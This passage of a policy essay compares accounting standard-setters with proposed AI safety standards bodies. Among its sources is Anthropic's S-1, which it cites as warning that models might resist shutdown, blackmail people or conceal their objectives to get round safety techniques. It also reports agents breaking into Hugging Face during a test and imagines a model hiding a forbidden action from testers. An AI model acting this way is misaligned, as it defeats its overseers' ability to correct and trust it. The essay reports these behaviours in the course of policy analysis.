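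A company that adopts the new software rule can apply it retrospectively, adjusting the earlier years in its report as though the rule had always applied, so that readers can compare them. It can also apply the rule only from then on, which is cheaper but leaves a break in the figures. METR took the equivalent of the retrospective approach when it made new estimates for earlier models using the revised tasks. That requires access to the old models, which developers often withdraw after a year or two. An AI standard that changed its tests twice a year would therefore have to require developers to keep retired models available to auditors, or at least to run each new model once on both the old and the new tests, so that readers could convert between old and new scores.

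## Studies of disclosure users: investors and the general public

A reader who can convert old scores into new ones still needs some way to act on the result. FASB and the IASB write for investors, lenders and other creditors, their primary users, who can act on what they read. FASB says it focuses on them because many cannot make a company give them information directly and so depend on what it publishes. Someone with 50 shares, for example, cannot ask to see the books the way a bank considering a large loan can. FASB accepts that regulators and other members of the public may find the reports useful, but it does not design the reports for them.

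The public depends on AI developers' reports in a similar way, but a shareholder can do far more with a worrying one.

### What investors can do with a report

Suppose a listed chain of bakeries reports that its profit has halved. Some shareholders sell, and the share price falls. Raising money by issuing shares now costs the chain more, and its managers' own shares lose value. The chain's bank may refuse a new loan or, if an existing loan requires a minimum profit, demand early repayment. Shareholders can vote against the directors at the next annual meeting. If the chain hid the bad news for a year, people who bought shares at the inflated price can sue for the difference.

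Most shareholders never read the accounts, and the system does not depend on their doing so. Analysts and fund managers read them, and their trades move the price at which everyone else buys. This gives some protection to shareholders who don't read the accounts.

Ray Ball and Philip Brown gave early evidence in *An Empirical Evaluation of Accounting Income Numbers* (1968) that investors responded to profit figures, regardless of what theorists thought those figures measured. For 261 companies on the New York Stock Exchange, they used changes in other companies' profits to predict how each company's profit would change in a given year. Over the 12 months up to the profit announcement, shares of companies that beat the prediction did roughly 7% better than the market, and shares of those that fell short did roughly 9% worse.

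But Ball and Brown found that 85% to 90% of the information in annual profit reached investors before the announcement, through quicker sources such as interim reports. Their study also cannot show that a disclosure law helps anyone, because the companies might have published their profits without one.

Amendments to American securities law in 1964 allowed a better test. Companies listed on the stock exchanges had had to publish accounts since 1934, but companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers, had not. The amendments extended the requirement to the larger over-the-counter companies. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, by Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), compared the companies the law affected most with similar listed companies it did not affect. Between the first proposal and the date the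 law took effect, shares in the affected companies returned between 11.5% and 22.1% more than shares in the unaffected ones. They gained about another 3.5% in the weeks around each company's announcement that it had begun to comply.

Investors therefore seem to have valued the duty highly. Greenstone and his co-authors could not tell how much of the gain came at the expense of insiders, who had been able to exploit what outsiders didn't know. They thought disclosure had also made managers focus more on raising share value. That could help or harm AI safety. If a developer's shareholders would gain from an early release, better disclosure to them may put more pressure on managers to release early.

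Even in accounting, standard-setters hear little from the investors they write for. *Making up Users* (Young 2006) traces how American standard-setters came to describe their reader as a rational investor who uses accounts to forecast cash. Young argued that they had largely invented this person, since they knew little about how real investors used accounts. According to FASB's first chairman, Marshall Armstrong, only 37% of those who replied to a 1970s consultation supported making usefulness for economic decisions the basic aim of accounts. Accounting standard-setting survives with so little input from investors because they can sell their shares instead. A board for AI safety that imagined a "concerned citizen" would get no such correction from the market, so it matters more who sits on the board.

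### Disclosures written for the public

Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known case in which ordinary people seemed to respond to a disclosure. In January 1998, soon after a television programme filmed dirty kitchens with hidden cameras, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants an A, B or C to display to customers. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that revenue began to depend on the grade, rising by about 6% at restaurants with an A and falling by about 1% at those with a C. They also estimated that the grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

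The last finding has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, 2019) used more hospital data and found no such effect. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before grading began, so admissions there would have fallen anyway once it ended. Ho's earlier study of several cities, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, so the grades did not help diners choose between them. In New York, a restaurant's score on one inspection poorly predicted its score on the next. The evidence that diners paid attention to the grades is therefore stronger than the evidence that the grades made them healthier.

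Pollution reports are a closer parallel to AI safety, because a factory can affect neighbours who never buy anything from it. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The law requires the factories it covers to report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that publicly traded companies in the first data release lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day it came out in June 1989. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

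Linda Bui and Christopher Mayer (2003) found that house prices in Massachusetts did not respond significantly to the figures. Investors, most of whom lived far from the factories, responded more than many of the people living nearby, presumably because they expected lawsuits, clean-up costs or stricter rules. This is the most encouraging precedent for using investors to protect the public, but it depends on the harm eventually costing the company money.

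Reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade, but actual releases may have fallen less. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with government air monitors and found that the monitors did not always confirm large reported reductions. The inventory also counted a pound of a mild irritant the same as a pound of a carcinogen. Still, researchers could check the companies' figures against independent measurements, which they cannot do with a safety score.

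The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that disclosure to ordinary people usually fails. Legislators like it because it costs the government little and seems to leave everyone free to choose. But people meet far more disclosures than they can read, and many would not understand them if they did read them. A disclosure short enough to read leaves out things that matter. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to 90 online software sellers and found that only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement.

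A letter grade in a restaurant window avoids much of this problem. It takes a second to read, diners see it while deciding where to eat, and there is usually another restaurant nearby. Disclosure to the public seems to need both a simple signal and an available alternative. System cards can run to more than 200 pages, so they are not a simple signal. A board could provide one by grading each model, at the risk of ending up like San Diego, but it would have more trouble ensuring that people have an alternative.

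### When the harm falls on someone else

A company that sees a C for biological safety on one AI model can buy another developer's model. A farmer who has never used a chatbot can't protect himself this way, because if a terrorist uses the C-graded model to start an epidemic, the farmer may still catch the disease. The terrorist can also read the grade, and may choose that model because of it.

Those most at risk may thus be neither customers nor shareholders. Investors' interests can also directly conflict with theirs. Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion and a new model would add $30 billion to its value, but there is a 1% chance that someone uses the model to cause an epidemic that costs $15 trillion. Even if courts held the developer fully liable, its shareholders could lose no more than the $1.5 trillion their shares are worth.

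| | Shareholders | Everyone, including shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | $30bn | $30bn |
| Expected loss from an epidemic | 1% × $1.5tn = $15bn | 1% × $15tn = $150bn |
| **Expected result** | **+$15bn** | **–$120bn** |

A shareholder who reads an honest report containing all these figures, and considers only this investment, should favour the release. The report would have served its purpose by accounting standards, and making it more accurate would not change the shareholder's decision.

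Many shareholders, however, hold shares across the whole economy. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose money on its airlines, hotels and shops in an epidemic, so it has a reason to oppose the release even if the developer would profit. This narrows the gap in the table but does not close it, because much of the harm from an epidemic, including the deaths, would not be reflected in the fund's value. The fund would also need enough votes to stop the release.

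The choice of reader changes what a report has to contain. An omission is material if it could change a user's decision, so a fact can be material to one reader and irrelevant to another. In American securities law, the reader is a reasonable investor. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) explains that for uncertain events, the courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect. Only the effect on the company counts, so in the example above, the courts' test would put the epidemic at $15 billion, not $150 billion.

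Other company reports already use a wider test. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and campaign groups, distinguishes financial materiality, which concerns investors and creditors, from impact materiality, which concerns effects on people, society and the environment. The IFRS Foundation's sustainability standards use financial materiality. The Global Reporting Initiative, whose standards many companies follow voluntarily, uses impact materiality, and the EU's sustainability standards require both. The two tests might give the following results for four events at an AI developer.

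| Event | Material to an investor? | Material to the public? |
|---|---|---|
| A two-day outage loses a large customer | Yes | Hardly |
| A chip supplier doubles its prices | Yes | No |
| Tests show that a profitable model gives useful help with a pathogen | Only if it could lead to lost sales, lawsuits or new rules | Yes |
| A model hides a forbidden action from its testers | Only if customers or regulators would react | Yes |

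A board for AI safety would have to use impact materiality, or a developer could leave the last two rows out of its report. In accounting, auditors often start by treating an error of more than 5% of pre-tax profit as material, then adjust for circumstances. Harm to the public has no total from which to calculate such a threshold, so a safety standard would have to list the kinds of finding that a developer must always report.

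### AI safety in securities filings

Most of what American companies tell investors about AI concerns business. At the AI Disclosures Project, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related filings that 1,741 companies made on Form 8-K between November 2022 and September 2025. Companies use this form to announce important events, usually within four business days. The filings mostly covered agreements, such as licences and computing contracts, and financial results. They rarely covered safety. An AI model classed the tone as positive in two-thirds of the 7,440 filings whose text the researchers could extract. Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together made only 56 of the filings.

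Tone is a crude measure because a negative filing may be about poor sales rather than safety. *Quality over Quantity* (2025), an earlier version of the study, came out before the team had fully analyzed the text. The later version adds results on tone but does not count filings about safety. Companies' silence is also partly due to the form, which has no item for AI incidents, so they mostly used a voluntary item for "other events".

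Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to add a disclosure item for AI incidents, modelled on its 2023 rule for cyberattacks, and a standing section on AI in the annual report. A company would file when, for example, a faulty model mispriced its loans or it lost access to another company's model that its product needed. They list changes to safety guardrails and a jump in jailbreaks among the signs that should make a company consider filing. But it would have to file only if the incident affected its operations, customers, compliance or financial results. A developer might therefore have nothing to report if its model deceived testers but still sold well. The proposal would improve reporting to investors but leave out much of what a safety standard is meant to cover.

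That omission was partly deliberate. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, argued that company filings should cover the risks of AI as a product shaped by the pursuit of profit, not the risk of a runaway superintelligence. They also complained that OpenAI and Anthropic, as private companies, did not have to file such reports.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its Form S-1, which a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) reports that the public version came out on 26 October and that 93 of its 335 pages covered risks. In the filing by SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models and listed in June, risks took up 38 of more than 250 pages. *Anthropic began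 trading after biggest IPO* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that OpenAI does not plan to go public until next year.

Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It warned that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*), and that models that help to build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picks out a passage that bears on any future standard. Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure how well aligned they are.

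At least one frontier developer now discloses safety risks in a securities filing, the S-1. Investors can sue over a false or misleading statement in an S-1 without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Readers of a system card have no comparable right, although shareholders of a listed developer might sue if a false system card misled them about the company's prospects. Strauss and colleagues count 33 securities class actions about false or misleading statements on AI from 2023 to the autumn of 2025. Any damages in such a case would go to shareholders.

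A long list of warnings also helps protect a company from lawsuits by investors who later claim that nobody told them about the risks, so the 93 pages are partly a legal precaution. SEC rules require a company to describe its material risks but not to say how likely they are. Anthropic presented the dangers mainly as things that could "adversely affect our business". Readers disagree about how frank it was. Nolan calls the warnings perhaps the wildest that a company going public has ever made. The blogger thezvi, who regularly reviews developers' safety documents, read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found that existential risk appears only briefly and that Anthropic plays down the danger considerably.

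Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers AI's risks to shareholders but not its risks to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". His own register of AI harms, which he promotes in the article, includes people whom a Dutch fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and doctors who lost skills by relying on AI. He points out that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects. Delaware law requires it to report periodically to its shareholders on how it has served those people. But only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue to enforce the balance. The law does not require the company to publish the report, and it gives the public no way to act on it.

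Anthropic's new shareholders have fewer powers than most. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single share, and that a trust elects four of the seven directors. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned shareholders they might find it hard to replace directors and managers. A fund that bought shares because it trusted the company's warnings, and later thought the company was ignoring them, could do little except sell.

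Investors bought Anthropic's shares eagerly. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold them at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and that they closed 17% higher on the first day, 19 November. Investors may still have believed the warnings. Anthropic had discussed these dangers in public for years, so the filing may have contained little news. The risk of extinction also gives investors no reason to prefer one investment to another. thezvi makes this point about Anthropic's bonds and shares, which would be equally worthless if AI killed everyone.

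### Who could act for the public

If the people at risk cannot use a safety report themselves, a standard-setter needs readers who can use it for them. Partnership on AI has made a rough map of who uses which report, based on general analysis rather than a survey. It considers securities filings essential reading for investors, regulators and insurers but of limited use to safety researchers. It rates system cards and incident reports as most useful to regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers. The coalition wrote its recommendations mainly to help companies report to investors and others under existing standards, and its *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* presents the benefit to governments, insurers and researchers as an additional one. A safety standard should serve governments, insurers and researchers first and treat the benefit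 to investors as additional.

| Reader | What it can do with a report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Test the model and publish what they find | Often depend on developers for access |
| Attorneys general | Sue over a false or missing statement | Need a law that sets a clear duty |
| Insurers | Raise the premium or refuse cover | Can lose no more than the policy limit |
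| Large customers | Buy from another developer | Care mainly about harm to themselves |
| Independent evaluators | Explain the results and challenge them | Cannot compel anyone |

Government institutes understand the reports best and have no product to sell. But Britain's AI Security Institute has no power to block a release, so findings such as its GPT-5.5 jailbreak matter only if the developer, a minister or a customer acts on them. Independent evaluators such as METR are in a similar position, and a developer can also decline to invite them back.

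An attorney general can sue on behalf of people who have never heard of the developer. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the state's law on frontier developers. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. A penalty would hurt the company more through bad publicity, or by leading customers and investors to bring claims, than through the payment itself.

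In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company began inspecting the boilers it insured, which also helped people who weren't its customers but lived or worked nearby. Boilers exploded often enough to give the company a reason to inspect them and to show which faults were dangerous. Insurers have no such record for AI catastrophes. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that the whole insurance industry might lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover one, CBS News reports. Insurers could use reports on common harms, such as AI-assisted fraud, but would probably exclude the worst harms from coverage.

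Large customers can switch providers, and Anthropic depends on a few of them, including Microsoft and SpaceX, for much of its revenue. But a customer can also push for fewer safeguards. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, Nolan reports. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a national security risk, a decision the company is still fighting in court.

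None of these readers has all three things an investor has: a personal stake, the skill to read the report (or a market price set by people with that skill), and the power to act alone. Together they might come close. A government institute or evaluator could read the full report and explain the problem, and then an attorney general could sue and customers could leave. A board for AI safety should therefore name as its primary users technical experts who act for the public, and write for them as FASB writes for people with a reasonable knowledge of business. Those experts would want every run, the harness and the transcripts, which the general public has little use for.

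Since 2000, SEC rules have generally barred listed companies from giving material news to favoured investors before everyone else. An AI standard written for experts would have to depart from this practice, because a full report on how a model could help someone make a weapon should not go to everyone. The standard would need a confidential version for the institutes and a public summary. The public would have to trust the institutes to object if the summary was misleading.

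The public version would still need enough detail for an attorney general to use. A court could not find a statement like "we take biological risks seriously" false, but if a developer writes that it is reporting every run of a test, a log showing more runs is evidence that the statement is false.

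## Case histories: how accounting boards kept or lost their independence

A rule that made developers report every run of a test would embarrass some of them and give them good reason to try to weaken it. FASB has faced companies in that position several times. It gave way over stock options in 1994 and bank losses in 2009, but held firm when stock options came up again in 2004. Each time, the outcome depended heavily on Congress.

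### Stock options, 1994 and 2004

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy the company's shares later at a price fixed today. Suppose a software company has revenue of $30 million and no costs except its 200 engineers, each of whom it pays $100,000 in cash plus options worth $50,000. Under an American rule from 1972, an option to buy at the current market price counted as no expense, because nobody could profit by using it on the day of the grant. The company would therefore report a profit of $10 million. If it had paid the whole $150,000 in cash, it would have reported no profit.

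In June 1993 FASB proposed that companies estimate the value of their options and report it as an expense. It received more than 1,700 letters, most of them hostile. Companies argued that nobody could value the options reliably and that start-ups would struggle to raise money, and the largest accounting firms sided with their clients. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging FASB to drop the idea. Senator Joseph Lieberman then introduced a bill requiring the SEC to approve every new FASB standard, which would have reduced the board to an adviser.

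In December 1994, FASB dropped its plan to make companies report stock options as an expense. Its final standard, issued the following year, encouraged companies to report the expense but let them disclose the figure in a note to the accounts instead. The board wrote in the standard that it chose this to end a divisive debate, not because it thought it was the best accounting. Arthur Levitt, then the SEC chairman, later said that urging the board to retreat was probably his biggest mistake in the job.

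Nearly every company chose to report the cost of stock options in a note. At the start of 2002, only two S&P 500 companies, Boeing and Winn-Dixie, counted options as an expense. After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, several hundred companies switched voluntarily to reassure investors. FASB again proposed requiring the expense in March 2004 and received more than 14,000 letters. In July the House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 for a bill that would have limited the expense to options held by a company's five top executives. This time the Senate did not act, and FASB issued its standard in December.

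The arguments about valuing options had hardly changed in ten years. But after Enron, senators had less to gain from helping companies report higher profits, and Sarbanes-Oxley had strengthened FASB's legal position. Investors had been given inflated profit figures for a decade, though careful readers could find the true cost of the options in the notes. A board for AI safety might also have to wait for a disaster before it could pass an unpopular rule, and the rule would not help the people already harmed.

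### Bank losses in 2009

During the financial crisis, FASB came under pressure over how banks reported losses on mortgage bonds. Suppose a bank paid $100 for a bond and expects to lose $10 because some homeowners have stopped paying their mortgages. Hardly anyone is buying such bonds, and the last one sold for $60. Under the rules at the start of 2009, the bank would often have to deduct the full $40 from its profit. Banks complained that prices in forced sales were far below what the bonds would eventually pay, and that using those prices made sound banks look insolvent.

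On 12 March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, that Congress would act if he did not. FASB published proposals within a week, gave the public about two weeks to comment and voted on 2 April. Companies gained more freedom to set aside prices from forced sales and use their own estimates. Banks could also keep part of the loss on a bond out of profit if they expected to keep the bond. For example, if its price had fallen by $40 but the bank expected only $10 of missed payments, the bank could deduct just the $10 from its profit and put the other $30 in a separate part of its equity. Two of the board's five members voted against this change to how banks split their losses. The Wall Street Journal later reported that 31 financial firms and trade groups had spent $27.6 million in the first quarter lobbying on this and other subjects.

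FASB had a reasonable case for some of the rule change. In December 2008, the SEC had recommended better guidance for markets with few sales, and when some bankers wanted fair value accounting suspended altogether, FASB refused. But investors had little time to object, and banks learned that a threat from Congress could change an accounting rule in three weeks.

### The international board

Gadinis, who offers the IASB as a model for AI, presents it as a club of insiders that became independent. Professional accounting bodies set up its predecessor, a committee in London, in 1973. On his account, the SEC would not accept the committee's rules until the committee changed, so the IASB replaced it in 2001. IASB members had to work full-time and cut their ties to accounting firms, and a separate foundation paid them. In 2009 securities regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission,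 formed a monitoring board that could veto appointments to the IASB "and nothing else". More than 140 jurisdictions now require the IASB's standards.

The IFRS Foundation's constitution and history support most of this, with some corrections. Two of the 14 IASB members appointed in 2001 were part-time. The regulators' veto applies to the foundation's trustees, who choose the IASB's members, so regulators are a step further from the standards than Gadinis suggests. But regulators also review how the trustees carry out their duties, and can refer accounting problems to the trustees and the IASB's chair.

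The new board still depended on money from the companies and accounting firms that its standards affected. The foundation cannot tax anyone, so at first it asked for donations. In February 2001 a partner at Arthur Andersen wrote in an email that the foundation had asked Enron for $500,000 over five years. Enron's chief accountant wanted to know whether the money would bring any formal or informal access to the rule-making process. Enron does not appear to have paid. Many countries have since arranged levies or public contributions, but the largest accounting firms still provide part of the budget.

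Independence from the profession did not protect the IASB from governments either. In October 2008 the European Commission threatened to override part of the IASB's rules unless the board let banks stop reporting some assets at market value. The trustees let the IASB skip public consultation, and within days it changed the rule and allowed banks to backdate the switch to July. Deutsche Bank avoided €845 million of write-downs this way and reported a pre-tax profit of €93 million for the quarter instead of a loss of about €750 million.

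The IASB's history gives some reason to hope that an AI standards body set up by developers could become independent. The SEC could make the IASB's predecessor committee reform because the committee wanted companies that used its rules to have access to American stock markets, and the SEC controlled that access. A government could similarly refuse to recognise an AI standards body until the developers gave up control of it. In accounting, though, the reform came 28 years after the committee was founded.

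### Why FASB's many payers matter

Until 2002, FASB also relied on donations from companies and accounting firms and on sales of its publications. Section 109 of Sarbanes-Oxley replaced the donations with a compulsory annual fee, which thousands of listed companies pay in proportion to their market value. The smallest companies are exempt, and the SEC reviews the amount each year.

Suppose a board costs $40 million a year. A company that accounts for 1% of the stock market's value would owe $400,000, and it could not withhold the money to protest a new standard. Even if it could, the board would lose only 1% of its income. If three AI developers voluntarily split the same cost equally, each would pay about $13 million, and any one of them could cut the budget by a third by leaving.

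A law could make the three developers pay, but the money would still come from only three companies. Thousands of listed companies have different interests, so a rule that some of them oppose may matter little to the rest. The rule on stock options, for example, hurt technology companies far more than companies that paid their staff mainly in cash. Frontier developers would be more likely to unite against a rule on failed safety tests. A legislature could bring in other interests by also charging cloud companies and large businesses that use AI models, since a bank that buys a model would often want stricter testing than its developer does.

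Secure funding does not guarantee a board's independence. FASB had been collecting its compulsory fee for about six years when it gave in to pressure in 2009. Because the fee kept companies from threatening the board's income, they asked Congress to threaten its authority.

### The developers' hold on expertise, models and computing power

FASB can hire people who know accounting as well as the companies do, because audit firms, investors and universities employ many thousands of them. An AI board would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it was supposed to restrain. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way the scarcest resource, and notes that they increasingly work for private companies. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the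 campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, agrees that rule-makers need the labs' expertise. But it argues that companies that might gain from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them, and that government should make the final decision on the standards.

The developers also own the models, so outsiders can test them only on the developers' terms, which include a non-disclosure agreement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. FASB can write a rule on revenue without seeing any company's contracts, but to find out whether a test for deception works, an AI standards board has to try it on a model. The board also needs a lot of computing power, which the developers and their partners mostly control.

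The independent evaluators that might correct the imbalance are small. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of groups, mostly non-profits, with no settled answer on who should pay them or how much access they should have. It reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. If so, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

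The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes a way to use developers' money without letting them buy influence. Developers would pay for shared testing equipment, while only neutral, non-industry money would pay for writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". This division seems right because testing frontier models at scale can take huge amounts of computing, whereas a few dozen specialists can write a standard, as FASB's staff do. The need for computing power is therefore a much stronger reason to accept developers' money for testing than for writing the rules.

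### Hassabis's proposal and its FINRA model

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He expected industry to provide most of its funding, because the body would need to attract world-class technical talent and pay for large-scale testing. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. According to TechCentral, independent members would form a majority.

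The body would choose benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier", and smaller models would be exempt. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their frontier models, up to 30 days before release, to be tested for cyber and biological dangers and for deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter, at first consulting the developers. Later it would write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

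This timetable suits AI much better than FASB's does. But consulting the developers on each update would give them four chances a year to get an inconvenient test removed, at least until the body had enough staff to write tests without their help.

Hassabis took his model, FINRA, from a different part of finance than Gadinis did. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) lists FINRA's jobs as making and enforcing rules for brokers, licensing them, watching the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolving disputes. FINRA can fine brokers or ban them from the industry, but it does not write accounting standards. A body like FINRA would mainly decide who may release an AI model and punish those who break its rules, whereas a body like FASB would decide what a developer's safety report has to contain.

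| | FASB | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (reported plan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject of its rules | What companies report | How brokers behave | Model testing and incident reports |
| Whom it licenses or certifies | Nobody | Brokers | Outside auditors |
| Power to punish | None; the SEC enforces | Fines and bans | Not set out |
| Who pays | Thousands of listed companies | Brokerage firms | Not announced; Hassabis suggested mostly industry |
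| Government overseer | SEC | SEC | None |

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and American law generally requires a firm to join before it can deal in securities with the public. FINRA can therefore expel one firm without losing much income, and the expelled firm loses its business. By contrast, a voluntary AI body with three member developers would lose a large part of its budget if it expelled one, and that developer could keep selling.

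Even so, critics accuse FINRA of going easy on the firms that fund it. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA can also label risky firms as "restricted", but it applied the label to none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on lawsuits over investments, counted at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG's clients benefit when regulators look lax, so its count warrants some caution. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, but some critics worry about the public members' own conflicts of interest. A majority of independent directors on an AI board would therefore help less than it might seem to, especially if most qualified candidates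 had worked for a developer or hoped to.

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed Hassabis's idea. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a safety research organisation, told Kahn's readers that the scheme needed a clear timetable for becoming compulsory and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release.

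### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would instead set up a body without it, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. The plan changed because a draft executive order had failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

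A Chinese-language summary of The Information's report, 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives more detail. The White House draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. Officials then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. The new body would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out what the developers' voluntary promises require, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should also do any testing itself.

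The developers had other reasons to go ahead. etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said the leading labs must create a safety standards body even without government support. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face during a safety test, which made the lack of common standards harder to defend. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that people in the industry doubted whether the federal testing centre had the expertise or money to examine increasingly complex models. The centre's director had resigned in July after about three months, Kahn reports.

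The plan would put three of accounting's four jobs close to the preparers. The authority would write standards as FASB does, certify auditors much as the PCAOB registers them, and might do some of the auditors' testing. If it approved an auditor who then missed a serious danger, it would have to investigate its own decision, and possibly its own standard. Accounting keeps these jobs in separate organisations, so the PCAOB can criticise an audit without having written the rules for the accounts or chosen the auditor.

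The list of candidates shows how hard it would be to find independent leaders. Those considered for the top posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. For scientific adviser, 李 names Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, a researcher who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both are respected for their work on AI safety, but Christiano would advise on standards for a company that the foundation helps govern. The list was provisional, and the working group had not approached everyone on it.

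Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he accepted the need for guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere competes with all three labs, so it would object whether or not the standards were fair. His worry is still reasonable, because the standards body would decide which models count as frontier models, a status Hassabis thinks would carry prestige. Hassabis's proposal would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the labs. Competitors who agree to produce less can break antitrust law even if they mean well, and they are more open to that charge without government oversight.

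ETV Bharat reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should take responsibility for its own products. Each developer would then choose its own tests, which is the problem a standard is meant to solve. According to 李, the authority did not expect to cover Meta or many open-source developers in its first round, though it might do so once their models were capable enough. A body that began with three willing members would be easy to start, but it could not make unwilling developers follow its rules. Chinese developers pose the same problem, and TechCentral notes that Hassabis did not explain how an American body would compel them to submit their models.

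By early December 2026 the three companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a charter or a chief executive. Amodei had asked for more than a voluntary body could provide. In an essay on 30 November he wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he wanted government agencies or licensed independent organisations to test models, and a regulator with the power to ban a dangerous release.

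David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large labs could absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than makers of small custom models. In July he had seen merit in Hassabis's plan, which exempts such models. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, has also warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors. In the stock options dispute, most companies wanted FASB to do less. An AI board may have to resist both companies that want weak rules and companies that want rules their smaller rivals can't afford.

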